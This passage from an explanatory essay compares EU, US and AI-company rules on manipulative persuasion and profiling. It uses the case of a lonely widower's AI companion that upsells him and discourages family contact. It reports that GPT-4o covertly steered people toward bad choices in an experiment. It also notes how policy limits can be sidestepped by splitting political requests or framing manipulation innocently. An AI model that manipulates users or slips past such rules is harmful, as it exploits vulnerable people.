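The case probably fails on the harm condition, because losing €20 a month would not seriously hurt most people. The Commission says that a companion that uses a humanlike manner to keep people engaged falls outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. But if the assistant went on to sell him €900 a month of extras and discouraged him from seeing his daughter, the money, isolation and dependence could together amount to significant harm.

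The smaller sale could still break consumer law, which has no such threshold. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Digital Fairness Act would replace, forbids misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to change a customer's decision. The next table applies the main rules to the €20 subscription.

| Rule | Recording that he is lonely | Using the record to sell to him |
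|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Allowed with a legal ground and proper notice, with stricter conditions if the record reveals something about his health | He can object to direct marketing, and the company must then stop |
| DSA advertising rules | Not covered | Probably not covered, because he is an adult and loneliness is not sensitive data as such |
| Existing consumer law | Not covered | Possibly unlawful as misleading or aggressive selling |
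| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Not covered | Possibly unlawful under a general ban on manipulative online interfaces |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not covered | Probably lawful, because the harm is too small |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not covered | Lawful, because loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities |

The proposed act would also change how authorities judge whether someone is vulnerable. It would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but it is unclear whether ordinary loneliness would. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability online depends on the situation. Anyone can be lonely, exhausted or short of money for a while, and companies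 can detect and adapt to such moments.

### The United States and a right against manipulation

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, as it did against Cambridge Analytica, but no federal rule forbids estimating an adult's susceptibilities. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of which let residents opt out of targeted advertising. California's goes further than most by expressly treating inferences about people's "psychological trends" and "predispositions" as their personal information. Texas forbids AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes.

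Freedom of speech also limits what American lawmakers can ban. Drug companies bought pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed so that their sales representatives could tailor their pitches. Vermont banned this unless the doctor agreed. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it restricted how drug companies could use the records but let others use them for other purposes. The records worked much like persuasion profiles, so the ruling suggests that a state would have trouble banning the use of such profiles only in marketing.

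The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation* (2025), he says manipulation may be presumptively wrong but can still be justified, for instance when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. A law against all manipulation would therefore forbid too much. It would also be vague, since people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

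Sunstein would start by banning particular practices, an approach he also defended in the earlier article *Manipulation as Theft*. He compares the worst manipulators to thieves because they take people's money or time without real consent. Such a law could easily cover a hotel that advertises a $200 room and adds $90 in fees later. The widower's subscription is harder to cover because he knew the price. Keeping a profile without using it takes nothing from anybody, so this kind of right would not prohibit it.

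### What AI developers forbid

Companies that build language models also have their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also has a test similar to Strudler's: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

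An operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) may restrict what Claude talks about but may not turn it against its users. If the widower's assistant were Claude, it would therefore break these rules, even though the sale probably wouldn't break Article 5.

The constitution doesn't forbid Claude from noticing that someone is lonely. Claude is supposed to care about users' long-term well-being, and to support someone who relies on it for emotional support while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to. It could hardly do this without drawing conclusions about them. These rules concern how Claude itself treats people, so if a campaign asks it to write a message that a human will send to anxious voters, Claude has to weigh the possible harm under other parts of the constitution.

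OpenAI covers the subject in two documents. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that a model should not steer users toward an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. A model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. This last rule applies to what the model writes, so a campaign might get around it by asking for fifty general messages and matching them to voters itself.

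OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers from using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also forbid classifying individuals by their personal traits or social behaviour, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Taken literally, this would stop a shop from using an OpenAI model to build persuasion profiles, even if it never used the profiles. This is the clearest ban on the profile itself in any of these rules, but it binds OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI, whose own assistant can remember details about its users.

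Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a danger on the scale of cyberattacks. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The framework calls for extra precautions when a model reaches a warning level, meaning that people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework concerns a model's capabilities, and harm to a single lonely customer falls far below its threshold.

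All these rules depend on companies enforcing them and models following them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, GPT-4o followed instructions to secretly steer people toward bad choices. Newer models may refuse more often, but an operator can describe a manipulative task innocently, for example as keeping customers engaged.

### The case for regulating each stage

The strictest rules apply to targeting, but mostly when it involves children, sensitive data or politics. Inference about ordinary adults is the least regulated stage. The GDPR attaches conditions to it, but no European law forbids a shop from inferring that a customer buys what other people buy. Storage is slightly more regulated, since people can ask to see the data a company holds about them and, in some circumstances, have it deleted.

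The best argument for regulating profiles is that their misuse is hard to prove. To apply Article 5 to the widower's case, an authority would have to find out what the assistant inferred, why it chose that Sunday evening, and what he would have done otherwise. The company has most of the evidence, and the widower may not suspect anything. The authority could more easily check whether the company holds a record of his loneliness and had a legal ground for making it.

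*Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity", 2026), a German commentary by the journalist Ingo Dachwitz, criticises the Digital Fairness Act for leaving online tracking and the data trade alone. He thinks the advertising industry has built the biggest surveillance apparatus in history to sell a few more shoes and diet drinks. If matching advertisements to personality adds as little as the better tests suggest, stricter limits on profiles might cost sellers less than they fear.

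Rules on profiles can fail in practice, though, especially if they depend on consent. People click through cookie banners without reading them. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a similar problem with the proposed act's rules on addictive features such as endless scrolling, which would mainly require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

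The case for regulating harm instead is that the same inference can help or hurt people. In its guidelines, the Commission approves of systems that detect when drivers are drowsy, and of banks that use customers' age or financial situation to protect them. A ban on estimating people's weaknesses would stop these uses too. Rules about records would also not cover a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which needed no stored profile. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention.

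The GDPR already contains a compromise called purpose limitation, under which a company must say why it is collecting personal data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. The betting company could therefore keep its blocklist of compulsive gamblers, but its marketing department couldn't use the list to choose who gets a free bet. The rule works only if someone outside the marketing department can check what the list is used for.
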